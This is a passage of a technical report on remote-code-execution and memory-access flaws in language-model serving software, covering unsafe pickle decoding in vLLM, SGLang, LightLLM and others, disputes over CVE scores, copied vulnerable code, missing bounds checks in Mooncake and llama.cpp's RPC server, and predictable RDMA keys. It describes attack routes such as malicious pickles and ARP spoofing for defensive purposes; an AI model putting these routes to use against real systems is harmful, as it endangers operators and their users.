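The other flaw affected V0 when an operator spread tensor parallelism over several hosts. The primary host published messages on a ZeroMQ socket, and each secondary host subscribed and unpickled them. An attacker who took over the primary could run code on all the secondaries by publishing a malicious pickle. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) describes the flaw as an "escalation point" for this reason.

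Closing ports on the secondaries would not have helped, because they opened the connections themselves, as LMDeploy's engine did, and needed the primary's messages to do their work. The attacker did not necessarily need to control the primary, either. Machines on a local network use the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) to find out which network card has a given address, and ordinary ARP cannot verify the answers. An attacker on the same network could send false answers, redirect a secondary's connection to another machine and publish messages from there.

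vLLM's maintainers chose not to repair this. They reasoned that V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, that they didn't expect many users to run tensor parallelism across hosts, and that a fix would be fairly invasive. They recommended a secure network instead. The newer V1 engine was not affected.

The advisory now contains contradictory information about a fix. An early copy of *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* listed no fixed version. vLLM's current page (2025) lists 0.10.0 as patched but still includes the statement that the developers decided not to fix the issue. The new version number probably dates from 5 December 2025, when GitHub last updated its record. In *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), which has the same update date, GitLab tells users to upgrade to 0.10.0. The project was phasing out its old V0 engine in 2025, so most likely the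 vulnerable code was removed with that engine and nobody revised the text.

This discrepancy mattered for some operators. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30165 vllm*, an entry in the security company's database, listed 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version. Anyone who relied on it would have considered versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.2 safe, but OSV now lists all of them as affected.

### Reports that the projects reject

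The maintainers object most strongly to reports about internal functions that they believe nobody exposes to a network. In March 2025, huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, published CVE-2024-9052 with a severity score of 9.8. It concerned `GroupCoordinator.recv_object()`, a function in vLLM 0.6.0 that unpickles the bytes it receives.

OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability in vllm.distributed.GroupCoordinator.recv_object* (2026) preserves a note in which the maintainers reply that vLLM does not use the code in the way the report describes, and that the danger arises only if someone builds on these internal functions and exposes them to a network. They also say they had no part in analysing the report or deciding to assign it a CVE. The identifier lasted three weeks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9052* (2025) dates its rejection to 10 April 2025 and now shows a score of 2.6.

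PyTorch had been through a similar dispute the year before, over CVE-2024-5480. In PyTorch's RPC framework, a worker can send a function to the master node for execution. The framework didn't restrict which function, so a worker could make the master run any code. Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 10 in June 2024 and that the researcher who found it received a $1,500 bounty. On 2 October 2024, huntr marked the identifier as rejected, according to the change history in *CVE-2024-5480* on NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

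The record gives no reason for that rejection, but there is one for a closely related case. CVE-2024-7804 also described remote code execution through PyTorch's RPC framework, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) explains that the advisory was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". This explanation seems right but incomplete. An RPC framework exists to run functions for other machines, so a filter on function names would have removed much of its use. The real problem is that the framework doesn't check who is making a request, as PyTorch's policy openly states.

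People who report such flaws reply that documentation doesn't keep a port closed. Operators start from default settings and copy example files, and if these expose a function, it is exposed whatever the developers intended. For example, LMCache's sample Kubernetes configuration made a server with a pickle decoder listen on every network interface.

### How the arguments fare against the two flaws

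The CVSS score has fields for the questions the two sides disagree on, such as where the attacker must be and how difficult the attack is. An "adjacent" attacker must already be on the same local network or in a similarly restricted group of machines. In version 3.1, the score for flaws of this kind is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part is 5.9 in all three rows below because everyone agrees that the attacker gains full control.

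| Flaw and scorer | Attacker's position | Difficulty | Privileges needed | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-47277, official record | Any network | Low | None | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-47277, Red Hat | Adjacent | High | None | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-30165, vLLM's advisory | Adjacent | Low | Low | 2.1 | 8.0 |

In *CVE-2025-47277*, Red Hat, a software company whose products include vLLM, makes the maintainers' case for a lower score. It classifies the flaw as Moderate, citing "non-default exposure" among its reasons. It points out that vLLM documented PyNcclPipe as an interface for secured internal networks, that few installations used it with the V0 engine, and that an attack required a misconfigured or poorly separated system.

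The point about rarity is fair, but the one about exposure is not, because PyNcclPipe listened on every interface by default, even when the operator chose a private address. The operator in the example above had used a documented option as the documentation intended. The maintainers can still reply that the same guide asks for an isolated network, and that a machine with an unfiltered internet address isn't on one. A firewall would have blocked the attack. But an operator who believes that a service listens only on a private address has less reason to check the firewall, so the misleading option is itself a flaw. vLLM treated it as one, although PyTorch did not.

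The argument from defaults is weaker for CVE-2025-30165. V0 was the default engine up to version 0.7.3, but operators always had to choose to spread tensor parallelism over several hosts. vLLM's guide recommends pipeline parallelism between nodes, but some operators had good reason to use tensor parallelism instead, since Xu and colleagues got their best latency on two nodes that way. For those operators, the subscription was a normal part of every run. The maintainers' defence in CVE-2024-9052, that nobody deploys the function as reported, doesn't apply here.

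The advice to use a secure network also does not prevent the main attack. In a typical deployment, the primary host runs the API server, which processes users' requests. An attacker who gets in through the API server, or through a library that decodes users' images or audio, can attack the secondaries from the one machine that the network must let through. Isolating a group of machines from outsiders does little to protect them from each other. If the group takes requests from the public, I would count the missing authentication as a weakness even when the developers have documented it.

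The maintainers' case is strongest for CVE-2024-9052, where the report showed no vLLM installation that exposed the function. But the label "internal" is reliable only if developers know what can reach a function. The PyNcclPipe flaw, published less than six weeks after that rejection, involved a similarly named function, `recv_obj()`, which also unpickled what it received. That function was also considered internal, but the store behind it was found to be listening on every network interface.

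vLLM documents its gRPC interface as private and unauthenticated, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* still covers a denial of service through it. This case may differ from the rejected PyTorch reports in that malformed requests trigger the failure. A legitimate client can send a malformed request by accident, so an engine that stops working when it receives one has a bug even if every sender is trusted.

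These disputes make vulnerability scanners less useful to operators. OSV's entry for CVE-2024-9052, published in June 2026, still lists a score of 9.8, more than a year after the rejection. In the forum thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a PyTorch user describes upgrading from 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a commercial scanner had flagged the RPC issue, then getting the same warning. PyTorch's developers replied that the distributed features are meant for a trusted environment, and the scanner's support team then removed the flag.

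A scanner can also miss an exposed TCPStore, and this error is harder to notice. PyTorch regards TCPStore's listening behaviour as intended, so there is no patched version for a scanner to compare against. A fully updated server can therefore pass the scan with a TCPStore open on all its interfaces.

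## How did the same flaw reach so many serving engines?

Between October 2024 and October 2026, researchers reported network sockets that unpickled incoming messages in eleven projects used for serving language models. SGLang's developers had copied such code from vLLM, and the developers of a few other projects probably did something similar. Most of the flaws reported in 2026 look more like separate mistakes by developers who needed to send a Python object and used Python's built-in tool for it. Developers of several projects also fixed one socket but left a similar one vulnerable, so an operator who installed the fixed version could still be exposed to the same kind of flaw.

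### The ShadowMQ study

Oligo Security, which named the pattern ShadowMQ in November 2025, argues that the flaw spread through copied code. In 2024, its researchers found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on language models, called `recv_pyobj()` on ZeroMQ sockets with no authentication. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2024-50050.

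Oligo then searched other engines and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". The original vLLM code contained the flaw CVE-2025-30165, which lets a compromised primary host take over the secondary hosts. According to Oligo, Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, so its developers may have copied code that SGLang had already copied from vLLM.

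In May 2025, NVIDIA fixed the flaw in TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) by having the receiver check an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key. BeyondMachines gives 0.18.2 as the fixed version. Modular switched Max Server to msgpack in June (CVE-2025-60455). When Oligo published its study, Sarathi-Serve, a research engine from Microsoft, still had the flaw, and SGLang's developers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis but made only incomplete fixes. Oligo lists no CVE number for either engine, so a scanner that relies on CVE numbers would not flag them.

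Oligo sells a product that watches running programs for the combination of pyzmq and pickle, so it has a commercial reason to present these flaws as one named pattern and to stress the ones that ordinary scanners miss. The individual findings don't depend much on Oligo's word, since SGLang's source code is public and Meta, NVIDIA and Modular all changed their software in response.

The claim that copying spread the flaw is less well supported. Oligo first found the flaw in Llama Stack, but it doesn't present Llama Stack as the origin of the copied code or identify a file that Meta's or NVIDIA's developers copied. It also suggests that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT spread the pattern by repeating common examples, but doesn't cite a case.

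### One vLLM file and its relatives

The code that SGLang's developers adapted has a longer history in vLLM. The file `shm_broadcast.py` contains a class, `MessageQueue`, that one process uses to send the same message to several others. GitLab's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM 0.6.2, where the class's `dequeue()` function passed whatever it received from a socket to `pickle.loads()`. The entry dates from 20 March 2025, when 0.6.2 was already several releases old.

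OSV's *vLLM Deserialization of Untrusted Data vulnerability* (2026) lists 0.6.2 as the last affected version. That is probably only the version the finder tested, since OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* places a later pickle flaw, CVE-2025-30165, in the same file, and that flaw affects versions up to 0.9.2. An operator who saw only the first entry could easily conclude that 0.6.3 contained a fix.

OSV's *CVE-2026-49121*, from June 2026, describes a flaw in AITER, AMD's library of fast operations for its own GPUs. A ZeroMQ subscriber unpickles the messages it receives, so one malicious pickle can run code on every remote worker at once. The vulnerable code is in `MessageQueue.recv()` in `shm_broadcast.py`. vLLM has a file with the same name, and its reference page, *shm_broadcast*, lists the same class and the same field, `remote_subscribe_addr`, for the address remote workers subscribe to. Two teams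 are unlikely to have chosen all these names independently, so AMD's developers most likely copied vLLM's file.

According to the OSV entry, an attacker can either reach the publisher's socket on the cluster network or give the workers a forged queue description containing the attacker's address. The first route seems to require more than network access, because an attacker who connects to the publisher receives messages but can't send any to the workers. The attacker would have to take the publisher's place, for instance with false ARP replies. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-49121* rates the attack as difficult and scores the flaw 8.1, while NVD scores it 9.8 on the assumption that the attack is easy.

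Red Hat also reports that its vLLM container images for AMD hardware include AITER versions 0.1.5 to 0.1.10.post2. These are all vulnerable, as the affected range runs through 0.1.14. An operator who updates only vLLM in such an image keeps the vulnerable AITER file, although the file is dangerous only if a worker uses AITER's queue across nodes. Red Hat expected a fix in AITER 0.1.15 or later and planned to release new images once it had the fix.

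### Repairs that covered one socket

vLLM's integration of Mooncake, which moved cache between prefill and decode hosts over ZeroMQ, had two flaws in the same component. A function called `recv_tensor()` led to `pickle.loads()`, which decoded the raw bytes from the network, as OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) explains. vLLM fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-29783, in version 0.8.0.

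Six weeks later, a second flaw in the same vLLM component received a CVE number. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) attributes this flaw, CVE-2025-32444, to a call to `recv_pyobj()`. Both flaws go back to version 0.6.5, so the second call was already there when the developers fixed the first. They may have missed it because a search for `pickle.loads`, the function named in the first report, would not find a line that calls `recv_pyobj()`. Operators who upgraded to 0.8.0 in March to fix the first Mooncake flaw had to upgrade again to 0.8.5.

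The second flaw, CVE-2025-32444, was also easier to reach. Its advisory states that the vulnerable sockets listened on all interfaces, and it has the maximum severity score of 10.0, against 9.0 for the first flaw, CVE-2025-29783. The advisory for the first flaw originally made the same claim about the Mooncake sockets. The maintainers later removed it because the socket that received the pickled data connected to a decode host named in a configuration file. NVD's *CVE-2025-29783 Detail* (2025) still has the old claim.

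LightLLM, an engine from the group ModelTC, had a similar flaw over a different kind of connection. In its disaggregated mode, prefill and decode nodes connect over WebSockets to a master node that coordinates them. A WebSocket is a long-lived two-way connection that begins as an ordinary HTTP request. The master passed binary messages from these connections straight to `pickle.loads()`, according to VulnCheck's advisory for CVE-2026-26220, *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE*. Operators couldn't avoid the problem by making the master listen only on localhost, because LightLLM refuses to start a master with that address.

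LightLLM also used pickle for data sent to workers. Its workers ask a separate process, the Config Server, for a list of masters. The Config Server replied with a JSON message containing a text field, which the worker converted back into bytes and unpickled. Someone checking which format the two processes used would have seen JSON rather than pickle.

When Valentin Lobstein, the researcher credited with CVE-2026-26220, reported the WebSocket flaw, an earlier report about pickle over ZeroMQ in LightLLM's multi-node mode had been open for 11 months. A developer had replied to the earlier report that the team would try to fix the problem soon.

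Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8395 · Lightllm · Lightllm* (2026) lists versions before 1.2.0 as affected. But version 1.2.0 had a pickle flaw in the Config Server. Any client that opened a WebSocket to `/visual_register` could run code on the server with its first message. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), published on 14 September, lists all versions through 1.2.0 as affected and gives no fixed version.

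### Five months of SGLang flaws

SGLang had the most of these flaws in 2026. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found two in February. One, CVE-2026-3059, was in a broker that accepts jobs for SGLang's image and video generation. The broker listened on every network interface, on the port one above the HTTP server's (30001 by default). SGLang had a `broker_host` setting for choosing the address, but the code ignored it, much as the store behind vLLM's PyNcclPipe ignored `--kv-ip`.

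The other flaw, CVE-2026-3060, was in the code that receives data from image encoders running separately from the rest of the model. That code unpickled messages in two places in one file. A server that handles only text opens neither socket by default. Orca counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads()` across SGLang's code and noted that different developers maintain the two vulnerable parts, so the two might be fixed at different times. SGLang's developers added the broker code on 5 November 2025, a year after Meta removed the same pattern from Llama Stack.

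SGLang's maintainers did not answer Orca or CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, so Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch for the broker. The patch made the broker listen on localhost and changed the message format to msgpack, but the receiver would still try pickle whenever msgpack failed, so that components not yet updated could keep working. As Orca pointed out, a valid pickle always makes the msgpack decoder fail, so an attacker's message would still have reached `pickle.loads()`. Only the new bind address stopped remote attackers. CERT/CC later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix for both flaws.

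Another socket in the image and video component remained vulnerable. The security company Antiproof had found the broker flaw independently and reported it to the maintainers on 10 March, the day before Orca published. The same report described this second vulnerability, CVE-2026-7301, in which SGLang's scheduler unpickled messages it received through a ROUTER socket. The report came some weeks before CERT/CC listed 0.5.10 as the fix for the other two flaws. In mid-May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) still listed no patch for CVE-2026-7301.

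CERT/CC's note gives the scheduler's default listening address as 0.0.0.0, while Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* gives the default in the code as 127.0.0.1. Antiproof's account is more specific and probably right. But it adds that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide sets the address to 0.0.0.0, so anyone who copied one would have ended up with 0.0.0.0 whichever default is correct.

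Antiproof found another decoder behind the public API. SGLang can let a client send a function, as text in a JSON field, that adjusts the probabilities of the next token. The server decodes this text with dill, which extends pickle. The flaw, CVE-2026-7304, is exposed only when an option that is off by default is turned on, but SGLang's documentation recommends that option for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. A firewall around the internal ports doesn't block the attack, because the message arrives through the port that serves customers.

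The next report, in July, was CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). It describes CVE-2026-14890, a flaw in the backup system for expert parallelism. When an operator enables this system, it opens a ZeroMQ PULL socket on an address that other machines can reach. SGLang's developers had begun to move their internal messages to msgpack by then, but the setting that controls the change, `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, was still true by default, so SGLang kept using pickle unless operators changed it.

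Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists all versions up to 0.5.14 as affected, including the release that fixed Orca's two flaws. CERT/CC had no patch to offer on 16 July, but the software vendor Action1 reports in *CVE-2026-14890* that a patch is available. An operator shouldn't rely on that report alone, and can check the setting's default value in the installed version.

### Two records for KTransformers

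KTransformers, an engine that runs large models on GPUs and CPUs together, may have two CVE numbers for a single flaw. OSV's *KTransformers Unsafe Deserialization RCE via balance_serve* (April 2026) describes a scheduler that listened on all network interfaces through a ZeroMQ ROUTER socket and unpickled what it received. The entry, for CVE-2026-26210, gives 0.5.3 as the last affected version and lists no fix.

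In July, OSV's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) described a scheduler with the same type of socket and the same bind address in versions through 0.6.3. Neither record mentions a fix between the two. Most likely, nobody had changed the code, and 0.5.3 was just the version that the first finder examined. An operator running 0.6.1 in May would have found no record that covered that version.

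In the entry for the later number, CVE-2026-63767, the description and the list of affected versions both include 0.6.3, but another field gives 0.6.3 as the fixed version. A scanner that relied on that field would report a vulnerable server as fixed. The actual fix is commit def0f93.

### The pickle flaws in one table

The table gives the date each flaw became public, or the repair date where Oligo gives only that. A condition such as "Mooncake in use" means that the version opens the socket only when that condition is met.

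| Project and CVE | Date | Component | Socket | Condition for exposure | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Internal messages | ZeroMQ | Socket reachable | Patch of October 2024 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-29783 | March 2025 | Mooncake, `recv_tensor()` | ZeroMQ, connects to the decode host | Mooncake in use | 0.8.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2024-11041 | March 2025 | `MessageQueue.dequeue()` | ZeroMQ | Attacker can send to the queue | None listed; 0.6.2 is the last version listed as affected |
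| vLLM, CVE-2025-32444 | April 2025 | Mooncake, `recv_pyobj()` | ZeroMQ, all interfaces | Mooncake in use | 0.8.5 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Broadcast between hosts | ZeroMQ SUB | V0 engine, tensor parallelism across hosts | 0.10.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-47277 | May 2025 | PyNcclPipe | TCPStore, all interfaces | V0 engine, PyNcclPipe in use | 0.8.5, bind address only |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Internal messages | ZeroMQ | Socket reachable | 0.18.2 |
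| Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Internal messages | ZeroMQ | Socket reachable | Patch of June 2025 |
| SGLang, no CVE listed | November 2025 | File adapted from vLLM | ZeroMQ | Socket reachable | Incomplete repairs at that date |
| Sarathi-Serve, no CVE listed | November 2025 | Internal messages | ZeroMQ | Socket reachable | None at that date |
| LightLLM, CVE-2026-26220 | February 2026 | Master node | WebSocket | Disaggregated mode | 1.2.0 |
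| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | March 2026 | Image and video broker | ZeroMQ REP, all interfaces | Image or video generation enabled | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3060 | March 2026 | Encoder receiver | ZeroMQ, all interfaces | Separate encoders that send over ZeroMQ | 0.5.10 |
| KTransformers, CVE-2026-26210 | April 2026 | Scheduler | ZeroMQ ROUTER, all interfaces | `balance_serve` mode | None listed |
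| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 | May 2026 | Image and video scheduler | ZeroMQ ROUTER | Generation enabled, server address set to 0.0.0.0 | None on 18 May 2026 |
| AITER, CVE-2026-49121 | June 2026 | `MessageQueue.recv()` | ZeroMQ SUB | Queue in use across nodes | Expected in 0.1.15 or later |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | July 2026 | Expert-parallel backup | ZeroMQ PULL, external address | Backup enabled | None on 16 July 2026 |
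| KTransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | July 2026 | Scheduler | ZeroMQ ROUTER, all interfaces | Scheduler port reachable | Commit def0f93 |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | August 2026 | Cache-free requests | ZeroMQ PULL, connects to an address from an HTTP request | Disaggregated serving | 0.16.0 |
| LightLLM, CVE-2026-90919 | September 2026 | Config Server | WebSocket | Config Server port reachable | None listed |
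| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | October 2026 | Multiprocess server | ZeroMQ | Server listens beyond localhost | 0.5.6 |

### Copied code or a convenient function?

There is good evidence that the flaw reached SGLang's adapted file and AITER through copying. The only evidence that Max Server's developers borrowed the logic is a statement by Oligo. In these cases, the flaw came with useful software, a queue that sends messages to many workers.

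The developers of LightLLM, LMCache and vLLM's PyNcclPipe each built a different way of moving bytes and then used pickle to turn the bytes into objects, so copying is a poor explanation for the flaw in these channels. LightLLM's master and Config Server use WebSockets, while vLLM's queue uses ZeroMQ. In LMCache the pickle was inside a msgpack message, and PyNcclPipe sent pickles through a TCPStore.

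The available evidence doesn't show whether Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM, KTransformers and LMDeploy copied the flaw or introduced it independently. A call to `recv_pyobj()` is one short line that two programmers could each write after reading pyzmq's manual. Evidence of copying has to be something more arbitrary, such as the comment in SGLang's file or AITER's field name. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* places LMDeploy's call in a function that handles the engine's own type of request. That looks more like new code than a borrowed queue, though a developer could have taken the idea from another engine.

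Convenience therefore seems to account for more of the flaws than copying does. Orca Security also blames pickle's convenience, which suits projects that change quickly. Developers who trust every machine on the network have little reason to stop using pickle.

The convenient function is usually pickle's own `pickle.loads()`, and only sometimes pyzmq's wrapper, `recv_pyobj()`. The descriptions of at least ten flaws in the table refer to `pickle.loads()`, while only three, those for Llama Stack, LMDeploy and the second Mooncake report, name `recv_pyobj()` as the vulnerable call. Banning `recv_pyobj()` in response to ShadowMQ would therefore have left most of these flaws unfixed.

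The two explanations are harder to separate within a single project. A developer who adds a new part to SGLang will probably look at how the existing parts exchange messages and do the same. That is a kind of copying, but it leaves no header comment. It would explain why developers kept adding new sockets with the old flaw while others were repairing earlier ones.

Copying still leaves some users without a warning, because CVE records name packages and a copied file belongs to a different package. Users of AITER got no warning from vLLM's record for CVE-2025-30165, and AITER's own record came 13 months later. When a project discloses such a flaw, its maintainers could search public code for the file's distinctive class and field names and warn whoever copied it. The header in SGLang's copy would have made it easy to find.

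That search would not have found LightLLM's WebSockets or the other independent cases. To repair those fully, each project's developers have to list every place where bytes from a network reach a decoder that can call functions, including dill and any pickle stored as text in another format. SGLang has more than 20 calls to such decoders and several groups of maintainers, so changing the default of one project-wide setting would protect more operators than patching another single socket, if every receiver applies the setting.

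## What can an attacker do when no Python object is decoded?

A message that contains only numbers can't name a function for the receiver to call, but it can specify a location in the receiver's memory. If the receiver doesn't check that location, the sender may be able to read secrets or overwrite data, and carefully chosen overwrites can lead to remote code execution. In autumn 2026, researchers disclosed critical flaws of this kind in Mooncake's transfer engine, which moves KV cache between nodes, and in the server that llama.cpp uses to spread a model over several machines. Other channels let outsiders receive internal messages or exhaust a machine's memory.

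### Messages that name a memory address

Every running process has its own range of virtual addresses, numbers that identify the bytes in its memory. Fast data channels often use these addresses directly. A decode node that has the address of a cache block in the prefill node's memory can request exactly those bytes, without either side converting them to another format. The request needs little more than an address, a length and a code for READ or WRITE.

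The same range of addresses also contains access tokens, other users' prompts and the pointers that determine which code the process runs next. The receiver therefore has to compare each request with the regions it has registered, meaning set aside for transfers. If a region begins at address B and is L bytes long, a request for s bytes at address a lies inside it when

a ≥ B, s ≤ L and a − B ≤ L − s.

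A request for 64 KiB that starts 32 KiB before the end of a 1 GiB region has a valid start address, but it fails the third condition because half of the requested bytes lie beyond the region's end. The shorter test a + s ≤ B + L is unsafe because 64-bit addition starts again from zero when the result is too large, so a request with a very large s could pass.

A correct range test still doesn't protect users of the same node from one another. Suppose a node registers a 40 GiB pool of KV cache as a single region. At 320 KiB per token, as in the Llama 3.1 70B example, the pool holds 131,072 tokens, enough for 16 prompts of 8,000 tokens. A peer entitled to one of these prompts could request the blocks of the other 15, and every request would pass the range test. To prevent this, the node needs a record of which peer may read or write which blocks. It also has to withdraw the permission when the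 transfer ends, since the engine will reuse the blocks for someone else's prompt.

### Mooncake's transfer engine

Mooncake often runs underneath another engine. PyTorch describes it as the data plane for SGLang or vLLM installations, where its transfer engine sends the cache from prefill workers and its store keeps caches for reuse.

In the design documented on Mooncake's *Transfer Engine* page, each process has a segment that logically covers its whole address space, but it registers only parts of that space, called buffers. Every read or write must fall within one of these buffers. The `remote_accessible` flag determines whether other nodes may use a buffer, so a program can register memory that serves only as the local end of a transfer.

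Before version 0.3.13, the code for transfers over TCP did not enforce this rule. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that reads the header of an incoming transfer. The header contained an address, a size and a READ or WRITE code, and the function used all three without checking them. A READ could return any part of the process's memory, including KV cache, prompts and secrets. A WRITE could corrupt any part of it and possibly run the attacker's code. The sender needed no credentials, only a connection to the data port. VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, scored the flaw 9.3 on CVSS 4.0.

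The record doesn't explain why the check was missing. One plausible reason is that Mooncake can use either RDMA or TCP. With RDMA, the network card checks each request against the registered regions, but with TCP the receiving program has to do this. Developers who add TCP as an alternative to RDMA can easily overlook the check because their RDMA code didn't need it.

Operating systems normally place a process's memory at random addresses, so an attacker wouldn't know where to look. But Mooncake's nodes need to know one another's memory addresses, so they publish them in a metadata service, which can be etcd, Redis or a small HTTP server. A node's entry lists the address, length and RDMA keys of each buffer. The HTTP version lets clients read, replace and delete entries.

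Mooncake's documentation tells operators not to bind this service to 127.0.0.1, because the other nodes must reach it, and suggests 0.0.0.0 for experiments. An attacker who can read from the service gets a map of the cluster's transfer buffers, and one who can write to it could probably disrupt transfers or misdirect them. The service therefore needs as much protection as the data port.

Operators have to check Mooncake's version separately from vLLM's. Upgrading vLLM to 0.8.5 fixed the pickle flaw in its Mooncake integration, which NVD's *CVE-2025-32444* covers, but did not change Mooncake's transfer engine. Mooncake 0.3.13 may not fix every flaw. OffSeq lists three more published on the same day, all rated high: a critical function without authentication and two ways to exhaust resources. According to Mooncake's documentation, any node can freely start reads and writes on the others, so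 a compromised node can still do harm inside the registered buffers even if every range check works.

### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp is an engine written in C and C++ that many people use to run models on their own computers. Its optional RPC server makes one machine's memory and processors available to a client on another. The client reserves buffers on the server, copies tensors into them and sends the operations to perform. For each tensor, it sends a description that includes a buffer, an address and the number of elements along each dimension.

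When the client asks for a copy from one tensor to another, the server has to check that the destination lies inside its buffer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server skipped this check if the destination had zero elements. Copying zero bytes could not have damaged anything, so the server must have taken the length of the copy from somewhere else, presumably from the source tensor.

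The fix for this kind of mistake is to calculate the number of bytes once, check it against the destination and pass the same number to the copy. The server should also refuse a copy between tensors of different sizes. It should check both ends of the buffer, because ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the official description, mentions destinations below the buffer's start. As in Mooncake, random memory placement gave little protection, because a protocol command returns a buffer's starting address.

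The flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server on builds b11450 to b12657. Build b12658 came out on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. ThreatRoundup scores the flaw 9.3 on CVSS 4.0, while Faisal gives 9.8, probably from the older version 3.1. The server listens on port 50052 and has no authentication. Its developers call it "fragile and insecure" in their documentation and warn against running it on an open network. PyTorch's developers give a similar warning about their distributed features.

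The same component had similar flaws before. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, the function that rebuilds tensors, `deserialize_tensor()`, skipped all bounds checks when a tensor's buffer field was 0, which let an attacker read and write any of the process's memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) explains that build b8492 fixed this by rejecting a missing buffer in one place, but left the operation code and its parameters unvalidated. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes another flaw in the same function, where unexpected tensor dimensions fail an assertion, which stops the whole program.

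| Flaw in the RPC server | Field that the server mishandled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34159 | Buffer field of 0 | Server skips all bounds checks |
| CVE-2026-78147 | Operation code and parameters | Server accepts them without validation |
| CVE-2026-86317 | Number of elements per dimension | Failed assertion |
| CVE-2026-137567 | Destination with zero elements | Server skips the bounds check on a copy |

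In two of the four flaws, the code skipped a check when it found a zero. Optional fields and empty tensors are legitimate, so a test with ordinary messages wouldn't reveal the problem. A reviewer has to trace each special value separately to see whether a later step still uses the address.

An operator also can't treat b8492 as a safe baseline. The newest flaw entered the code about 3,000 build numbers later, so people who kept llama.cpp up to date after the first repair eventually installed it. GitHub issues about the two flaws in between closed automatically because of inactivity, according to their records, and Debian still lists its packages of versions 0.2.0 and 0.4.0 as vulnerable to the assertion flaw. Faisal cites an analysis that counts the November flaw as the third critical one in this component in about five weeks.

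### What an RDMA key protects

An RDMA network card performs the kind of check that Mooncake's TCP code lacked. According to *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019), a security analysis of RDMA, the card creates and stores two keys for each registered memory region, an lkey for local access and an rkey for remote access. Other machines must send the rkey with each request, and the card compares the request with its stored record before it accesses the memory.

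A request outside the registered regions fails this check. But the protection depends on outsiders not having the rkey, and cards have not always made it hard to guess. In all three generations of cards that *A Double-Edged Sword* examined, the keys followed simple patterns, and those of the first 500 regions rose in sequence. Guessing a random 32-bit rkey would take about 2.1 billion attempts on average, but an attacker who knows the sequence may need only a few hundred.

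The attacker also has to guess the region's address, which is easier when a system registers a few large regions. In-memory storage systems tend to do this, and an engine with one big cache pool would too. But a wrong key normally breaks an RDMA connection, which slows guessing and may alert the operator. Newer cards may also choose less predictable keys than cards from 2019 did.

An attacker who can watch the traffic can read the rkey instead of guessing it, because the rkey travels in the request header and RDMA has no built-in encryption, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out. RoCEv2, the common version of RDMA for Ethernet networks, adds a checksum to each packet to catch transmission errors, but the checksum uses no secret, so a forger can compute a valid one. Packets also carry sequence numbers, which a network card uses to recognise the next packet of a connection.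 *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for network cards with extra security functions, cites earlier work in which researchers hijacked existing RDMA connections despite both the keys and the sequence numbers.

The card bypasses the operating system and therefore its access controls, so closing ports with a firewall on the host may have no effect on RDMA traffic.

The RDMA connection manager, the software through which programs open and close connections, assigns each connection a secret key that a request to disconnect must contain. *NeVerMore* (2022), a study of storage systems that use RDMA, reported that the manager drew one random number when it loaded and derived the later keys from it in a predictable way. Two connections made one after the other were therefore likely to have keys that differed in a single bit. A program with ordinary user rights could exploit this to close other users'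 connections.

That attack doesn't reveal memory contents, but on a serving node it could interrupt cache transfers. It works even when the machines encrypt and authenticate their RDMA traffic with IPsec, presumably because the false request comes from an already authenticated machine. Encryption between machines can keep rkeys secret from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a hostile program on a legitimate node.

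Even a secret, unpredictable rkey covers a whole region. In the 40 GiB example, the card would accept a request for any of the 16 prompts from a peer that has the key and an accepted connection. To restrict each peer to its own blocks, an engine has to register smaller regions, which takes time, or have its own software select what to send.

### Open broadcasts and exhausted memory

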